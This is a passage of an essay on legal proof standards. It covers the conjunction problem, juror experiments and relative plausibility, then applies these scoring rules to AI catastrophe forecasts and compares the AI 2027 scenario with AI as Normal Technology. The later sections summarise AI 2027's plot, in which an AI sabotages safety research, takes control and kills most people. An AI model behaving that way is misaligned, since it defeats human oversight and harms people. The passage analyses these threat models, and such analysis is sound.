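So far we have treated the jury as having a single opinion. Levmore (2001), in *Conjunction and Aggregation*, points out that agreement among jurors can justify more confidence than any of them has alone. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member.

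Suppose an element is equally likely to be true or false before the vote, and each of 12 jurors has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. If ten vote yes and two vote no, the odds that it is true are 1.5⁸ to 1, or about 26 to 1, which is a probability of 96%. If a claim has three independent elements and each gets the same vote, the claim is 89% likely to be true, so the plaintiff should win easily.

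But jurors hear the same witnesses and then talk to each other. One convincing liar can mislead all 12. And if the jurors have already taken one another's opinions into account and still think an element is 60% likely, we can't count their agreement as extra evidence.

Levmore also argues that requiring a large majority can substitute for multiplying the elements' probabilities. If ten of 12 jurors must agree, the plaintiff has to persuade some who are hard to convince, so the typical juror will probably be more confident than the tenth to be persuaded. Suppose the tenth juror puts each of three elements at 60% and the typical juror puts each at 80%. By the typical juror's figures, the whole claim is 51% likely (0.8³), so the plaintiff just deserves to win. A court could ask jurors for their probabilities directly, but Levmore expects they would answer strategically, for instance by exaggerating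 to outweigh the others.

Adding elements increases the effect of multiplying their probabilities but doesn't raise the required majority. A claim with six independent elements, each 80% likely, would be only 26% likely, yet the same ten votes on each element would still win the case. The typical juror may also be no more confident than the tenth.

### How lay people decide

Most of this debate is about how jurors ought to reason. Irvine ran four online experiments to see how people without legal training actually reason.

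In the first, 766 people read about Bill, who bought a house from Steve and then found tree roots in the pipes. Steve had known about a plumbing problem but had described the plumbing as "excellent". Some participants read a version with strong evidence of fraud, in which Steve knew the repair would last only about a year and a good inspector had missed the problem. Others read a version with weak evidence, in which Steve's plumber had told him the repair was permanent and Bill's cheap inspector had warned him to be careful. Irvine also varied whether Bill had to prove two elements or four.

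On average, people gave Bill's case a probability of 82% when the evidence was strong and 53% when it was weak. The number of elements made no visible difference. The average was 66% with two elements and 68% with four, and about three quarters of each group found for Bill. Yet a claim with two extra requirements can't be more likely than the same claim without them. Irvine's statistical test ruled out even the smallest drop that multiplying would have produced, which counts against the explanation that people thought the extra elements were almost certain.

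The second experiment gave 93 people the weak version with four elements and varied the instructions. One group read that if all the elements were more probably true than not, they should find for Bill. The other group read that Bill had to prove his case and each element, but wasn't told that proving the elements was enough. In the first group 57% found for Bill, compared with 54% in the second. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. A longer experiment in 1990 showed people videos of a civil trial and compared verdict forms that asked about each element with forms that asked only for a verdict. The type of form didn't change who won, but people using the detailed form awarded higher damages.

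Irvine's third experiment shows most clearly how people combine elements. Its 251 participants each judged 12 cases with two elements, whose probabilities Irvine supplied. They had read an explanation of independence, and Irvine told them that the elements were independent. Each participant's answers over all 12 cases revealed which method they were closest to using:

| Method | Answer for elements at 60% and 70% | Participants |
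|---|---|---|
| Average the two | 65% | 139 |
| Multiply them | 42% | 21 |
| Take the lower | 60% | 20 |
| Take the first | 60% | 16 |
| Take the higher | 70% | 8 |
| Take the second | 70% | 2 |
| No clear method | – | 45 |

More than half of the participants averaged, while only 8% multiplied and about as many followed Clermont's weakest-element rule. Averaging would explain why the number of elements made no difference in the first experiment, because the average of four 60s is the same as the average of two. It also lets a strong element make up for one that the plaintiff has failed to prove. Elements at 40% and 90% average 65%, which seems high enough to win, although a plaintiff who fails on one element should lose under every rule that scholars have proposed for this problem.

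In four of the 12 cases, each element was more than 50% likely, but the product of their probabilities was below 50%. In those four cases, 68% of participants found for the plaintiff every time, and 9% never did. The verdicts for the plaintiff aren't necessarily mistakes, since the instructions left some doubt about which rule applied. But under any instructions, it is a mistake to estimate that two independent facts with probabilities of 60% and 70% are 65% likely to both be true, because the correct figure is 42%.

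A short lesson and quiz on probability helped. Irvine gave them to some participants before the cases and to the others afterwards. Of those taught first, 12% multiplied, compared with 4% of the rest.

The last experiment replaced the numbers with phrases such as "somewhat likely", which are closer to what jurors think about. Of its 399 participants, 124 had to turn the phrases into numbers in every case. Among those 124, 60% averaged their own numbers and 5% multiplied them. Legal training may not prevent such errors, since Norwegian law students in a 1978 study also overestimated how likely facts were to be true together.

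Irvine's participants worked alone, but real jurors can correct one another. Allen cites a study which found that juries in Arizona corrected nearly half of their errors about their legal instructions during deliberation. If jurors combined elements as people did in Irvine's third experiment, about two in three 12-person juries would include at least one person who multiplies. That person would usually have to persuade a majority who average.

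## Relative plausibility: comparing whole stories

The rules described so far check the plaintiff's claim, or each element of it, against a threshold. Ronald Allen thinks civil juries compare the two sides' stories instead. In 1986 he proposed treating a trial as a comparison between the plaintiff's full account of what happened and an equally detailed one from the defendant. He developed the idea with two other law professors, Michael Pardo and Alex Stein, under the name relative plausibility. In later versions jurors choose the more plausible explanation, and Allen and Pardo deny that "plausible" just means "probable".

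Several contributors to an April 2019 symposium on the theory in *The International Journal of Evidence & Proof* had serious doubts about it. In *Evidence, probability, and relative plausibility*, Allen and Pardo (2023) nevertheless describe a "paradigm shift" in which their account is replacing probability theory as the best explanation of legal proof.

### How jurors compare two stories

*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng 2013) gives the example of a car crash. The plaintiff says the defendant was speeding and the crash injured her neck. The defendant says he wasn't speeding and she already had the neck problem. The plaintiff's story has to include every element of her claim, here careless driving and causation, because otherwise it could all be true and she would still have no case.

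Jurors then decide which story makes more sense. Allen and Stein list four things to consider:

- Coherence: whether the parts of the story fit together.
- Consilience: whether one story ties together separate kinds of evidence, such as skid marks and medical records.
- Causality: whether the story explains how one event led to the next.
- Coverage: how much of the evidence the story accounts for.

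Jurors compare the two sides' stories and don't ask whether the plaintiff's is more than 50% likely. She wins if her story is more plausible than the defendant's, and a tie goes to the defendant.

Suppose the skid marks suggest a fast car and the plaintiff's doctor has no record of earlier neck trouble, but the defendant's brother, who was a passenger, testifies that they were within the speed limit. The plaintiff's story explains the marks and the records, and the brother's loyalty could explain his testimony. The defendant's story explains the testimony, but it needs extra details, such as a wet road and a visit to a different doctor, to explain the marks and the records. Most jurors would probably prefer the plaintiff's story. The choice is harder when one story is more coherent and the other covers more of the evidence, and the theory has no formula for weighing the criteria against each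 other.

Comparing whole stories is a form of inference to the best explanation, the reasoning a doctor uses to pick the disease that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. It also fits the "story model" of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, in which jurors make sense of evidence by arranging it into a story.

Allen wrote in 1991 that a juror in a criminal trial should vote to acquit if they see a plausible scenario consistent with innocence. The prosecution therefore needs a plausible story of guilt and must also leave no plausible story of innocence. A jury might have to acquit even if it finds the story of guilt much better than the story of innocence.

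Allen and Pardo accept that a party's explanation may be disjunctive, joining several possibilities with "or". For example, the driver could say that he wasn't speeding and that, even if he was, the plaintiff's neck was already injured.

### Cheng's version with numbers

Defenders of relative plausibility say that it makes the conjunction problem much less serious. Jurors judge complete stories, so they don't need to multiply the probabilities of the elements. The defendant's story is also a conjunction. If the driver says that he was doing 39 in a 40 mph zone and that the plaintiff hurt her neck in an earlier fall, he needs both claims to be true. Each doubtful detail makes his story less likely, just as it does hers.

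Cheng, a law professor who was also studying for a doctorate in statistics, turns this into a rule about probabilities. The plaintiff wins if

P(plaintiff's story | evidence) / P(defendant's story | evidence) > 1.

Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that the defendant was speeding and 60% likely that the crash caused the injury, and that these two facts are independent. There are then four possible stories:

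| Was he speeding? | Did the crash injure her neck? | Who should win? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Plaintiff | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| Yes | No | Defendant | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% |
| No | Yes | Defendant | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% |
| No | No | Defendant | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

The plaintiff wins because her story, though only 36% likely, is more likely than any of the other three. Cheng credits this observation to Charles Nesson, who also wanted such plaintiffs to win.

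Extra elements no longer hurt her case, because the elements that her story shares with a rival cancel out when we divide her story's probability by the rival's. Against a rival in which only causation is false, for example, the ratio is 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. With ten independent elements at 60% each, her story's probability is 0.6% and the most probable rival's is 0.4%, so the ratio is still 1.5.

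Cheng concludes that the conjunction problem disappears. In one respect it does, because a plaintiff who proves each independent element also has the most probable story, so the two tests can't conflict. But the ratio test therefore gives the same verdicts as the rule that proof of each element is enough, including the same mistakes. In 1,000 cases like the one in the table, 640 defendants would pay despite not being liable, and with ten elements 994 would.

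Cheng calls the result "entirely general", but the calculation relies on the elements being independent. In the fraud example, the seller's knowledge and the buyer's reasonable belief tended not to occur together. Suppose there is a 40% chance that only the first is present, a 40% chance that only the second is, and a 20% chance that both are. Each element is then 60% likely, so the buyer has proved each one separately, but the buyer's whole story is only half as likely as either alternative, and the buyer loses under the ratio test.

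### Whether the rival stories count together

The three stories in which the driver isn't liable have a combined probability of 64%. A horse with a 36% chance of winning may be the favorite in a race of four, but anyone who bets on it at even odds should expect to lose money. Whether the plaintiff wins therefore depends on how many of the rival stories the defendant can use at once:

| What the defendant may argue | Probability | Winner against the plaintiff's 36% |
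|---|---|---|
| "I was speeding, but her neck was already injured" | 24% | Plaintiff |
| "I wasn't speeding", with nothing about her neck | 40% | Defendant |
| "I wasn't speeding, or her neck was already injured, or both" | 64% | Defendant |

In the second row, the defendant wins by leaving something out. A story with fewer details is more likely to be true, so a comparison is fair only if both sides have to be equally specific, as Allen's 1986 proposal required.

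Cheng doesn't let the defendant combine stories in either of these ways. The jury compares the plaintiff's story with each full alternative separately, because Cheng thinks jurors are meant to arrive at a single account of what happened. Some grouping is still necessary. The driver may say that he was driving carefully without naming an exact speed, since naming one would make his story far less probable. Cheng therefore lets a party group possibilities within one element, such as all the speeds below the limit, but not across elements.

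This makes the verdict depend on how the law divides a claim. If a statute treated "injuring someone by speeding" as a single element, the driver could deny it on any ground and would win, 64% to 36%. With two elements, he loses on the same evidence. Schwartz and Sober had made the opposite point about multiplication, that rewording a claim shouldn't change its probability.

Allen and Pardo have a different difficulty, because they do accept disjunctive explanations. If the driver may offer all three alternatives as one explanation, the plaintiff has to beat their combined probability of 64%, and the conjunction problem returns in full. If he may not, someone has to specify which disjunctions are acceptable. Fairness doesn't settle the question, because making the defendant choose one story treats both sides alike, while the law deliberately requires the plaintiff to prove every element and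 lets the defendant win if any one fails.

Cheng derives the ratio test from the harm done by the two possible mistakes. If both are equally bad and there are only two possible stories, choosing the more probable one minimizes the expected harm. When the defendant's story is that the plaintiff's is false, the two probabilities add up to 100% and the test is the familiar 50% threshold. But the derivation doesn't apply to four stories when three of them lead to the same verdict. Cheng accepts that judging each story in isolation is "almost certainly suboptimal" if trials are meant to maximize social welfare. He defends the practice only by assuming that trials are meant to find one true narrative.

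### Starting both sides level

A comparison of stories also needs a starting point. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one story against another, after the evidence, are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | plaintiff's story) / P(evidence | defendant's story).

Cheng suggests that courts treat the two sides' stories as equally probable before considering the evidence. The plaintiff then wins if the evidence is more probable under her story than under the defendant's.

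This could explain a well-known puzzle. A bus forces a driver off a dark road, and she sees only that it was blue. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the blue buses in town, so it seems 80% likely to be responsible, but courts generally refuse to award damages on statistics alone. In Cheng's version, the jury compares how probable this evidence would be if the bus belonged to the company and if it belonged to someone else. The company's share of blue buses would be about the same either way, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the plaintiff hasn't proved her case.

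The same reasoning protects people who are almost certainly liable. If 999 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo got in without paying, the organizers still couldn't recover the ticket price from a spectator picked at random.

Ignoring the prior odds can also make courts find too many defendants liable. Cheng discusses a problem by Kahneman and Tversky in which 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness to a hit-and-run says that the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness gets the color right 80% of the time. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 of the 15 Blue cabs as Blue and wrongly report 17 of the 85 Green ones as Blue. So only 12 of the 29 cabs reported as Blue, or 41%, would be Blue. But the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a court that starts by assuming the two companies are equally likely to be responsible would hold the Blue company liable.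 Cheng doesn't recommend this "base rate blindness". He thinks it is a drawback that courts accept in order to treat the parties equally at the start.

### Whether plausibility is a kind of probability

Cheng's model resembles Allen and Pardo's theory but differs from it, because Allen and Pardo don't think jurors compare probabilities. Schwartz and Sober reply in *What is Relative Plausibility?* that they can't tell what jurors are supposed to compare instead. They find three possible theories in Allen and Pardo's work.

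In the first reading, plausibility is probability, and the only change is that the plaintiff no longer needs more than 50%. Allen and Pardo's example suggests this reading. They argue that a plaintiff whose story has a probability of 0.4 should beat a defendant whose story has a probability of 0.2, because the plaintiff's version is "twice as likely to be true".

The second possibility is that jurors judge the probability of the whole story without putting a number on each element. Schwartz and Sober don't object to this, since they also want jurors to judge the whole claim and then use the elements as a check. Allen and Pardo likewise expect jurors to confirm that the winning story "includes" each element, but they don't explain how doubtful an element can be and still count as included. Schwartz and Sober therefore deny that the theory escapes the conjunction problem.

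The third is that plausibility has its own rules. Schwartz and Sober ask whether "X and Y" could then be more plausible than X alone. If it can't, a story still loses plausibility as it gains elements. If it can, jurors might prefer a story because of details that make it less likely to be true. This could easily happen with the criterion of causality, as it did when forecasters rated a diplomatic break and an invasion of Poland that would explain it as more likely than the break alone.

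Allen and Pardo argue that numerical probabilities for events at trial are meaningless unless something more supports them. Schwartz and Sober compare such numbers to the volume control on a television, where the scale from 0 to 70 is somewhat arbitrary but 60 is still much louder than 20. A numerical probability is also no more subjective than calling a story "very consilient".

The Swedish legal scholar Christian Dahlman looked for a definition of plausibility in the literature on evidence and couldn't find one in English. Dahlman (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, distinguishes twelve meanings and expresses all of them in terms of probability. The first six are these:

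| A hypothesis is plausible if it is… | In terms of probability |
|---|---|
| Possible | Above zero |
| Likely to some degree ("very plausible") | Any figure |
| Worth taking seriously | Clearly above zero, but below 50% |
| Probable | Above 50%, but well short of certain |
| The front-runner | Higher than for any other hypothesis considered |
| Predictive | The evidence is about what we would expect if it were true |

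The other six are variants of the third, fourth and fifth. Each adds either that the judgment rests only on general background knowledge or that new evidence could easily change it.

The plaintiff's 36% story in the crash example is plausible in the sense of being the front-runner and in the sense of being worth taking seriously, but not in the sense of being probable. The last meaning in the table is weaker than it sounds. If a woman is murdered and the police find her husband's DNA on her clothes, his guilt is a plausible explanation in this sense because we would expect to find the DNA if he killed her, but we would also expect to find it if someone else did.

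Dahlman thinks this already causes scholars to misunderstand one another. In an example by Hylke Jellema, somebody commits a murder on a small, unpopulated island. One suspect has a medical condition that makes him an unlikely killer, but a thorough investigation indicates that nobody else had the opportunity, so he is very probably guilty. Jellema calls the story of his guilt implausible and concludes that Allen's criminal standard would wrongly acquit him. Dahlman expects that Allen would convict, because no plausible story of innocence remains. Jellema uses "plausible" to describe how the story looked before the investigation, and Allen presumably doesn't. Two judges who disagreed in this way could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

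Allen replied to such complaints in 2010 that plausibility "can exist happily as an undefined primitive". Every theory must leave some terms undefined, and people can often rank explanations without being able to say how. But if plausibility is undefined, we can't tell whether a plaintiff with a 36% story should win, because that depends on which of Dahlman's meanings the law uses.

Other scholars think the two sides are closer than they appear. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, finds relative plausibility attractive as a description of how juries find facts, and sees no conflict between it and the main probabilistic theories of evidence. *Rebooting the new evidence scholarship* keeps the comparison of explanations but defines plausibility through probability and uses decision theory to determine what courts should do. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* points out that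 Allen and Pardo mainly attack a narrow kind of probability theory, which is strictly numerical, judges each element separately and makes no comparisons. Cheng's test is both probabilistic and comparative, so refuting the narrow kind wouldn't prove that jurors need something other than probability.

### What jurors actually do

Allen and Pardo present their theory mainly as a description of real trials. They cite the story model, the way lawyers present their cases, and the wording of jury instructions. Schwartz and Sober object that lawyers' storytelling doesn't show how juries decide. Jurors who think in stories could still ask whether the plaintiff's story is more than 50% likely. A few jurisdictions tell jurors to compare the strength of the two cases, but most ask them whether the plaintiff's claim is "more probable than not".

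*Thin empirics* (Simon, 2019) is a more sympathetic critique. Simon tends to agree that relative plausibility gives the best account of legal proof, but finds no testable hypotheses or data in Allen and Pardo's article and doesn't think the story model can make up for their absence. Hastie, who helped create that model, called the theory "promising, but insufficient" in the title of *The case for relative plausibility theory* (Hastie, 2019).

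Irvine found that extra elements made no visible difference to the verdicts. We would expect this if people judged the house buyer's story as a whole, but averaging would explain it too. A better test would hold the plaintiff's story fixed and vary how believable the defendant's is. If relative plausibility is right, the plaintiff should win more often when the defendant's story is less believable, even when the evidence for her own is no stronger.

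### Defendants who tell no story

A sharp recent criticism from legal practice is Schachtman Law's May 2025 blog post *The Relative Implausibility of Relative Plausibility*, which argues that defendants often have no story of their own and don't need one. Instead, they try to show that the plaintiff's story is unsupported. Allen and Stein had written that a defendant could in theory just deny the complaint but that this "virtually never occurs", and the post objects that they cite no data for this.

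Its main examples are two large groups of lawsuits in which people blamed their illnesses on the herbicide Agent Orange or on silicone breast implants. Judge Jack Weinstein granted the defendants summary judgment, ending the cases without a trial, because the plaintiffs' evidence of causation was too weak. He didn't ask whether the defendants had a better explanation of the illnesses. Under a similar rule in Pennsylvania, a court can dismiss a case if the plaintiff's own expert witnesses contradict each other on an essential question, however weak the defense is. The rule doesn't apply to contradictions between the defendant's experts.

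Cheng's partial reply is that jurors will construct the best story they can for a defendant who offers none. The ratio test also applies only after the plaintiff has produced enough evidence to have a case worth deciding, so it needn't explain why judges dismiss some claims earlier. This handles Agent Orange reasonably well, but it is less convincing when the defendant argues that nobody knows what caused the plaintiff's cancer. "Something else caused it" may well be true, even though it isn't much of a story. Schwartz and Sober raise the same kind of case, and complain that Allen and Pardo dismiss it as "idiosyncratic".

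Ho (2019), in *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, also doubts that legal proof is comparative. The asymmetry in the Pennsylvania rule supports that doubt, because a purely comparative test would treat contradictions the same way on both sides.

### When the best story is still improbable

Philosophers of science call this the problem of the bad lot. The best available explanation may be a poor one, because nobody has thought of the true one or has any reason to mention it. In Allen and Pardo's example, the plaintiff's story has a 40% chance of being true and the defendant's has 20%, which leaves a 40% chance that neither is true. Schachtman Law gives a similar case with stories at 40% and 30%, and concludes that the plaintiff should lose because she hasn't shown that her story is more likely than not. That is the conventional rule, but the dispute is over whether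 courts actually follow it.

Allen and Pardo think it unfair to make plaintiffs disprove explanations that nobody has presented. Schwartz and Sober have some sympathy with this and add that the missing explanations might favor the plaintiff. For example, the driver might have been texting instead of speeding. If the defendant is liable in more than a quarter of the missing 40%, the total probability of liability passes 50% and the plaintiff deserves to win even by the usual standard, though in practice she may have to prove the particular carelessness she alleged. If the defendant isn't liable in any of the missing stories, a verdict for the plaintiff is wrong 60% of the time.

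Jurors may not notice the gap. Research on the story model suggests that people dislike holes in a story and fill them by guessing. If jurors ignore the missing 40% and divide all the probability between the two stories they heard, the plaintiff's share is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. They would then find for her under either rule, and we couldn't tell from their verdicts which rule they had followed.

One fix is to also require the winning story to reach some minimum probability, but extra elements then count against the plaintiff again. Suppose the minimum is 20%. A plaintiff with three independent elements at 60% each just passes, at 21.6%, while one with four fails, at 13%. A minimum of 50% restores the conventional rule, applied to the whole claim. Allen and Pardo avoid this by not setting a number, but this leaves them with no answer for a plaintiff whose story is the best available but very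 unlikely.

The problem is more serious in criminal trials, where a conviction on the best of several weak stories would be intolerable. *Abduction, IBE and standards of proof* (Tuzet 2019) defends the theory by arguing that jurors must also consider whether the best explanation meets the standard of proof. That would prevent such convictions, but this second test doesn't compare stories. Cheng keeps the comparison but requires the evidence to be k times more probable on the story of guilt than on the story of innocence, with k chosen to keep wrongful convictions below an acceptable rate, such as one for every 20 innocent people tried. Cheng admits that calculating k for a real trial might be extremely difficult.

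If the defendant stays silent, Cheng expects jurors to think of innocent stories and compare each one with the prosecution's. Here too it matters whether they count the stories separately. Suppose guilt is 70% likely and there are ten innocent stories, each 3% likely. Jurors who consider them one at a time may find none plausible and vote to convict, although there is a 30% chance that the defendant is innocent.

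## Applying the legal scoring rules to AI catastrophe

Legal scholars wrote their scoring rules for trials, and neither they nor the people who forecast AI catastrophe have endorsed using the rules on those forecasts. But applying them is a quick way to find out which rules measure how likely the catastrophe is.

### Testing each step

If an argument has five steps, each with a conditional probability of 80%, the whole claim has a probability of 33%. The argument therefore meets a more-likely-than-not standard applied to each step, but not one applied to the whole claim.

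The same rules give these results for some of the estimates in earlier sections:

| Estimate | Steps below 50% | Weakest step | Average step | All steps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 80% | None | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 3 and 5 | 40% | 64% | 5.1% |
| Lifland | None | 65% | 83% | 30% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 4, 5 and 6 | 5% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Soares (three steps) | None | 85% | 92% | 77% |

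Eli Lifland's numbers pass the element test at every step, so a court using that test would find that catastrophe is coming, even though his own figures put the probability of this whole chain of events below 50%. Only Soares's estimate passes both the element test and the test applied to the whole chain.

Carlsmith's chain fails the element test at steps 3 and 5, but rewording it to split those steps would change the verdict. His third step claims both that safe systems are much harder to build and that dangerous ones still look attractive to deploy. If the first claim is 63% likely, and the second is 63% likely given the first, their joint probability is still about 40%. The fifth step splits just as naturally, into people losing control and people never regaining it. The argument then has eight steps, all above 50%, and the total is still 5.1%.

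Clermont's weakest-element rule would score Carlsmith's argument at 40%. That can't be the probability of catastrophe, because Carlsmith gives only a 21% chance that the first three steps all hold, and a catastrophe by this route requires three more. If Carlsmith lowered his estimate for step 1 from 65% to 41%, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 3.2%, but the score would stay at 40%.

The weakest-element rule gives an upper limit only for unconditional probabilities. The unconditional probability of Carlsmith's fifth step is about 5%, plus a little for takeovers that skip one of the earlier steps. The rule then gives nearly the right answer, but only because that figure already comes from multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps.

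No scholar defends averaging, but most of Irvine's participants did it. A reader who averages Carlsmith's six figures will get 64%, more than twelve times his estimate.

### Seven stories from one chain

Relative plausibility compares whole stories, and we can make some from Carlsmith's argument by asking which step fails first. Six independent elements would produce 64 combinations of true and false. Carlsmith's later steps mostly make sense only if the earlier ones hold, so seven stories are enough:

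| What happens by 2070 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems aren't feasible | 1 − 0.65 | 35% |
| They are feasible, but the incentives to build them are weak | 0.65 × 0.20 | 13% |
| The incentives are strong, but safe systems aren't much harder to build | 0.52 × 0.60 | 31.2% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build, but AI never does $1 trillion of damage | 0.208 × 0.35 | 7.3% |
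| AI does the damage, but people keep control | 0.135 × 0.60 | 8.1% |
| AI takes control and creates a good future | 0.054 × 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe | 0.054 × 0.95 | 5.1% |

Catastrophe ranks sixth of seven. Under Cheng's ratio test it beats only the story in which AI takes over and all is well.

The ranking depends on how we group the rivals. Merging the two stories in which dangerous systems exist but people stay in charge gives one story at 15.4% and puts catastrophe fifth of six. Merging all the rivals into "no catastrophe" puts catastrophe second of two, at 5.1% against 94.9%. Splitting the rivals raises catastrophe's rank. The first story could become seven stories at 5% each, depending on whether the obstacle was a shortage of chips, a war, a lack of new ideas and so on. If we also split the third story into seven equal parts, the second into three, and the fourth and fifth into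 two each, there are 22 rivals, all below 5.1%. Catastrophe is then the most probable story on the list, although its probability is still 5.1%.

Catastrophe can also be the most likely single story without any artificial splitting. In the argument with five steps at 80%, catastrophe has a probability of 33%, while the most likely alternative, that the first step fails, has 20%. With Lifland's numbers, catastrophe comes second at 30%, behind the 35% chance that APS systems aren't feasible. AI has since met much of the definition in step 1. If that step is now certain and Lifland's other figures stay the same, catastrophe rises to 46%, and the next most likely story, in which safe systems turn out not to be much harder to build, has 22.5%. The total chance of avoiding catastrophe is still 54%.

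A headline calling catastrophe "the most likely outcome" would be accurate on those numbers, but many readers would take it to mean a probability above 50%.

### Two stories about the future of AI

Allen describes relative plausibility as comparing stories by their coherence, consilience, causality and coverage instead of by numerical probability. Two widely read accounts from April 2025 are developed enough to compare this way, although neither team wrote its account for that purpose.

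*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario. Lifland, a co-author, summarizes the plot in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. AI speeds up research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, until the AI can do all the coding and then all the research. China steals the company's model, which intensifies the race. About a year after AI automates coding, it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

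The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, the AI builds successors that share its goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works. Lifland says the team struggled to write a realistic good ending in which humanity needed more than those few months to solve alignment.

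The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes causes and doesn't tell a story. They argue that new AI methods affect the world only after companies turn them into products, people learn to use them, and organizations rearrange their work, and that each stage takes time. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control. They call this their median outcome and don't give probabilities.

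These are the main things each story has to assume:

| | *AI 2027*, racing ending | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI takes over AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next | The need for real-world data and experiments limits what self-improvement can achieve |
| Control | The AI's goals differ from its makers', who see warnings and carry on | People can control AI without first solving alignment |
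| Use | Rivalry pushes companies and governments to hand over real power within a few years | Organizations change slowly, above all where mistakes are dangerous |
| Outcome | AI can survive without people and kills them | Society can withstand the harms and recover |

The scenarios in both columns each depend on several steps all holding. A reader who looks for weak points only in *AI 2027* will find plenty, but the safe future in the right column also needs several things to go well.

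#### Detail and fairness

The first story is much more specific, so it is less likely to come true exactly. Lifland says the team tried to make it as plausible as possible at that level of detail. For example, the scenario gives the AI one particular kind of goal, which Lifland recalls thinking was perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

Choosing the most likely event at every point wouldn't have made the scenario realistic. If a very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it most likely won't happen in any given month. But there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once over three years (1 − 0.97³⁶), so a scenario without surprises can be improbable as a whole.

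Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this difficulty by leaving out the details. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they recall telling the *AI 2027* team that 2027 would look much like 2025, and they don't think writing scenarios for 2035 or 2045 makes sense within their view. Leaving out details is a reasonable way to avoid false precision, but it gives a vague story an unfair advantage when compared with a detailed one. A fair comparison uses the broad claims in the table, which don't depend on the exact date of a theft or the choice of weapon.

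#### Coherence and causes

Both accounts are coherent. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing them may produce an inconsistent "hodgepodge", and say that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". But they also say that someone can consistently accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument. This allows a middle position, in which hospitals and law firms change slowly while AI systems become hard to control.

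*AI 2027* explains better than Narayanan and Kapoor do how one event leads to the next. That is a reason for caution, since a causal story led Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters to overrate a combination of events. Narayanan and Kapoor have more historical evidence for the causes they propose. Besides electricity, they cite self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop, and a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases after doing well in its developer's own tests. These examples are evidence of how long people take to adopt a technology safely, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that does its own research, because there has never been one.

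The *AI 2027* team bases its reply on this gap. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make arguments about AI's limits irrelevant.

#### The evidence of 2026

Much of the evidence doesn't favor either story, because both predicted it. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, the two teams agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do virtually everything that top humans can. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had noted that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. These figures fit Kapoor and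 Narayanan's view well and *AI 2027* almost as well, so the likelihood ratio between the two stories is close to 1.

Evidence about AI research is more useful for telling them apart, and it has led the *AI 2027* team to move forecasts both later and earlier. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year for AI as good as top humans at nearly everything, but their medians were later, between 2028 and 2031. By the joint statement, the medians had moved to between 2030 and 2035. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for the full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

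In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They also listed what the scenario had gotten wrong: China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, the leading American companies were less secure than in the scenario, and AI hadn't risen in a survey of public concerns as they had predicted.

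Both teams published again on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that METR had estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speedup by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. They now think AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

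On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they too expected rapid gains in capability. But they see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

Both findings can be true, since AI can greatly speed up a laboratory's coding and experiments without being able to choose a good question. METR is also unsure of its estimate and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, the first assumption in the *AI 2027* column looks more plausible than it did a year ago.

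Narayanan and Kapoor have paid more attention to self-improvement as well. Their original essay hardly mentioned it, but they have since conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends their framework "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. They continue to claim that obstacles outside the laboratory would still slow AI's effects on society.

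#### From the better story to a probability

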